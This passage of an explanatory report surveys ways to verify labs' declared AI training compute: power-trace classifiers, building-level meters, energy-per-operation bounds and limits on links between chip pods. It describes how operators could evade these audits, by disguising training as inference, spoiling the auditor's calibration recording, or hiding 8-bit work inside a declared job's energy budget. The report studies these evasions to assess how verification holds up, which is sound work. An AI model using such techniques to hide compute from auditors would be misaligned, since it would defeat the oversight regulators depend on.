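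Operators can also disguise training. The hardest disguise to detect mixes a lot of inference with occasional LoRA updates. When the detection software had no prior examples of this disguise, Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell as low as 43%, and Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48% and 88%. Gargiulo and Kulp restored theirs to at least 98% by adding a rule that detects the dip in power during each update. They set the rule so that it mistook none of their inference or non-AI recordings for training, but it could still misclassify new recordings.

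Disguises cost the operator something too. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads* includes a useful independent test of the 97% classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two versions, one trained on ordinary work and one that had also seen disguised training. The study ran both on its own recordings:

- The ordinary version wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt processing, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's text. But it missed all the training in the hardest case, where training and inference shared a chip without pausing for each other.
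- The version that had seen disguises caught the hidden training, but also classified all the prompt processing as training.

The model in this test had 168 million parameters, far fewer than any of the 17 models used to train the classifier, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, an auditor using either version would not have known in advance which mistake it would make.

The study's own method has a different weakness, which is that the auditor has to record the declared work on the operator's chip, and the operator can spoil the recording. When the study mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm's sensitivity, the monitor no longer detected the hidden run that was hardest to catch. It also gave no false alarms, so it would have seemed to work perfectly. The auditor therefore has to watch the recording being made and occasionally test the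 monitor with training she knows about.

An auditor's sensor may also pick up more information than she needs. Researchers have used physical signals from AI chips to recover a model's design and even its parameters. A slower sensor would reduce that risk, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one in 256 of their samples barely affected the classifier.

### Recognising training in a whole data centre

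Putting a sensor on each of 100,000 chips would be expensive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter on the building's power supply would be enough. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results together, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. The researchers wrote software to track this rhythm as it drifts.

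On simulated data, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms on 1% of inference. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step widely, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the software still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, a model trained this way needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same loss, so an operator disguising a 10^26 FLOP training run might have to use about 1.9 to 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

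The simulation used no measurements from a real data centre, and many of its settings were the researchers' own choices. Other jobs with a regular rhythm would also set off the alarm.

None of these methods counts FLOP. A detector that correctly classifies a workload as training gives the same result for a run of 10^24 FLOP as for one of 10^26. A meter that tracked the repeating pattern of activity in a run could in principle count its training steps, but the auditor would still need proof of the batch size and the number of active parameters in the model to calculate the FLOP.

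### How far power and time limit the total

An electricity meter can't directly count a chip's operations, because some operations use far more energy than others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The number format accounted for most of the difference. The values being multiplied also changed the energy use by nearly a factor of two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer circuits than multiplying varied numbers.

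An operator can use this variation to hide work:

1. It declares a 16-bit job that could plausibly use 2.19 picojoules per operation.
2. It runs the job on data that needs only 1.10.
3. It spends the energy it saved on hidden 8-bit work, which can take as little as 0.51.

The meter shows the same total as it would for an honest run. In the paper's experiments, this trick hid work equal to 41% of what the chip could have done at its 16-bit peak. The calculated upper limit was 116%, which is above 100% because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

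The auditor can lower that upper limit if she knows more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Most work that could be hidden, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in its declared format | 116% |
| She has re-run the declared work and measured its energy, and knows the chip's clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two realistic AI workloads | 7.1% |
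| The chip was warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |

The second row is harder to reach than it may seem, because a chip uses less energy per operation at a lower clock speed and no method for checking that speed from outside is ready to use. Without such a method, re-running the work leaves the limit at around 100%.

Even 5.9% is too much for a claim close to a threshold. At their 16-bit peak, the invented lab's chips could have performed 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and 5.9% of that is 5 × 10^25. The lab's model was only 1.5 × 10^25 below the limit it claimed. The comparison is rough, because the percentages come from A100s and may differ for H100s. Kimpson and colleagues also measured single chips and don't yet know how to extend the limit to a building full of them.

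A meter is much more useful at a small site. On A100s, 10^26 operations at 0.51 picojoules each would use 14 gigawatt-hours even if the chips only multiplied zeros, and about 70 with the realistic workloads. An A100 site that used less than 14 gigawatt-hours over a period almost certainly didn't perform 10^26 operations in that time. Newer chips need less energy, so someone would have to measure the minimum for each type. The invented lab's 100,000 chips would use about 330 gigawatt-hours at full power, far too much to rule out 10^26 operations this way.

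The number of chips and the length of a run also limit its compute, whatever the meter reading. A thousand H100s running for 100 days can't perform more than 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a 16-bit format. An auditor with a chip count and a meter reading could therefore rule out a small site as the location of a large run, without knowing what the site computed.

### Limits on connections between groups of chips

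An auditor could worry less about hidden work if the chips available for it couldn't work together. In ordinary large-scale training, chips exchange their results after every step. Some proposals would let chips communicate at full speed only within an approved group, or pod, and would slow all traffic between pods. Ansari describes a version that would limit traffic outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second, while an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second within it.

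Suppose two pods are training a model with 100 billion parameters and have to exchange a 16-bit adjustment for each one, or 200 gigabytes per step. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a second, the exchange takes 200 seconds, while the step itself might take one second. This assumes the limit applies to the pod as a whole. If each of 256 chips in the pod could send 1 gigabyte a second, the exchange would take less than a second and the limit would achieve almost nothing.

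With an effective limit, each pod would have to work alone. A pod of 256 H100s at 40% utilization performs about 9 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. The invented lab would need 17 undeclared pods working together to bring its model's total above 10^26 FLOP.

Better training methods are making connection limits harder to enforce. If the two pods exchanged results once every thousand steps instead of every step, the 200-second delay would add only about 20% to the training time. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections. One group of researchers he cites calls the long-term usefulness of connection limits "increasingly questionable".

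The limits would also not stop a lab from having isolated pods generate synthetic training data or practice attempts and send them to the main cluster. Text is much smaller than the adjustments to a model's parameters. At about four bytes per token, a link of 1 gigabyte a second could carry 250 million tokens a second, far more than a pod could generate. The Commission's rules would count much of that work as training compute.

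Chips with built-in limits of this kind don't exist. An inspector could restrict a cluster's outside cables and switches instead, which would be much quicker to arrange. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of what speed limit would stop a frontier run without hampering legitimate scientific computing.

### Readiness in late 2026

Ansari rated each mechanism in April 2026, and several of the studies above came out later:

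| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters for data centres | Usable now for rough detection | A simulated test of detecting training, and measured limits for hidden work on A100s |
| Software that recognises training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Tests against more than 20 disguises, mostly successful |
| Signed counts of operations | Needs research and development | – |
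| flexHEG | Needs research and development | – |
| Limits on outside cables and cluster size | Possible soon, with engineering work | – |
| Limits built into chips | Speculative | – |

Sceptics have reason to call the hardware unproven. One review cited by Ansari rates on-chip mechanisms as having "low technological readiness" because no working prototypes exist. Another calls remote enforcement "highly speculative". Only the first criticism applies to signed counts, since they don't enforce anything. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it works by measuring power and is far from producing a signed total for a whole cluster.

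Researchers are paying more attention to verification methods. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed methods including confidential computing, re-running work and physical sensors.

New chips will take years to make a difference. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to their designs, and that older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034. Ansari quotes a slightly slower estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for the chips to spread.

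Until then, a lab could do its undeclared work on older chips, so signed records from new ones would support an at-least claim years before they could settle an at-most claim. Petrie and Aarne expect firmware and software updates to be the fastest fix for older chips, but these would rely on the limited security the chips already have. Adding a guarantee processor to existing servers would take longer than an update but less time than waiting for new chips. One way is to replace the network card that links each server to the rest of the cluster. The card handles the traffic between servers, and cloud companies such as Amazon already make their own. But it has no access to what passes between chips inside a server, and an attacker could disconnect it more easily than a processor built into the chip.
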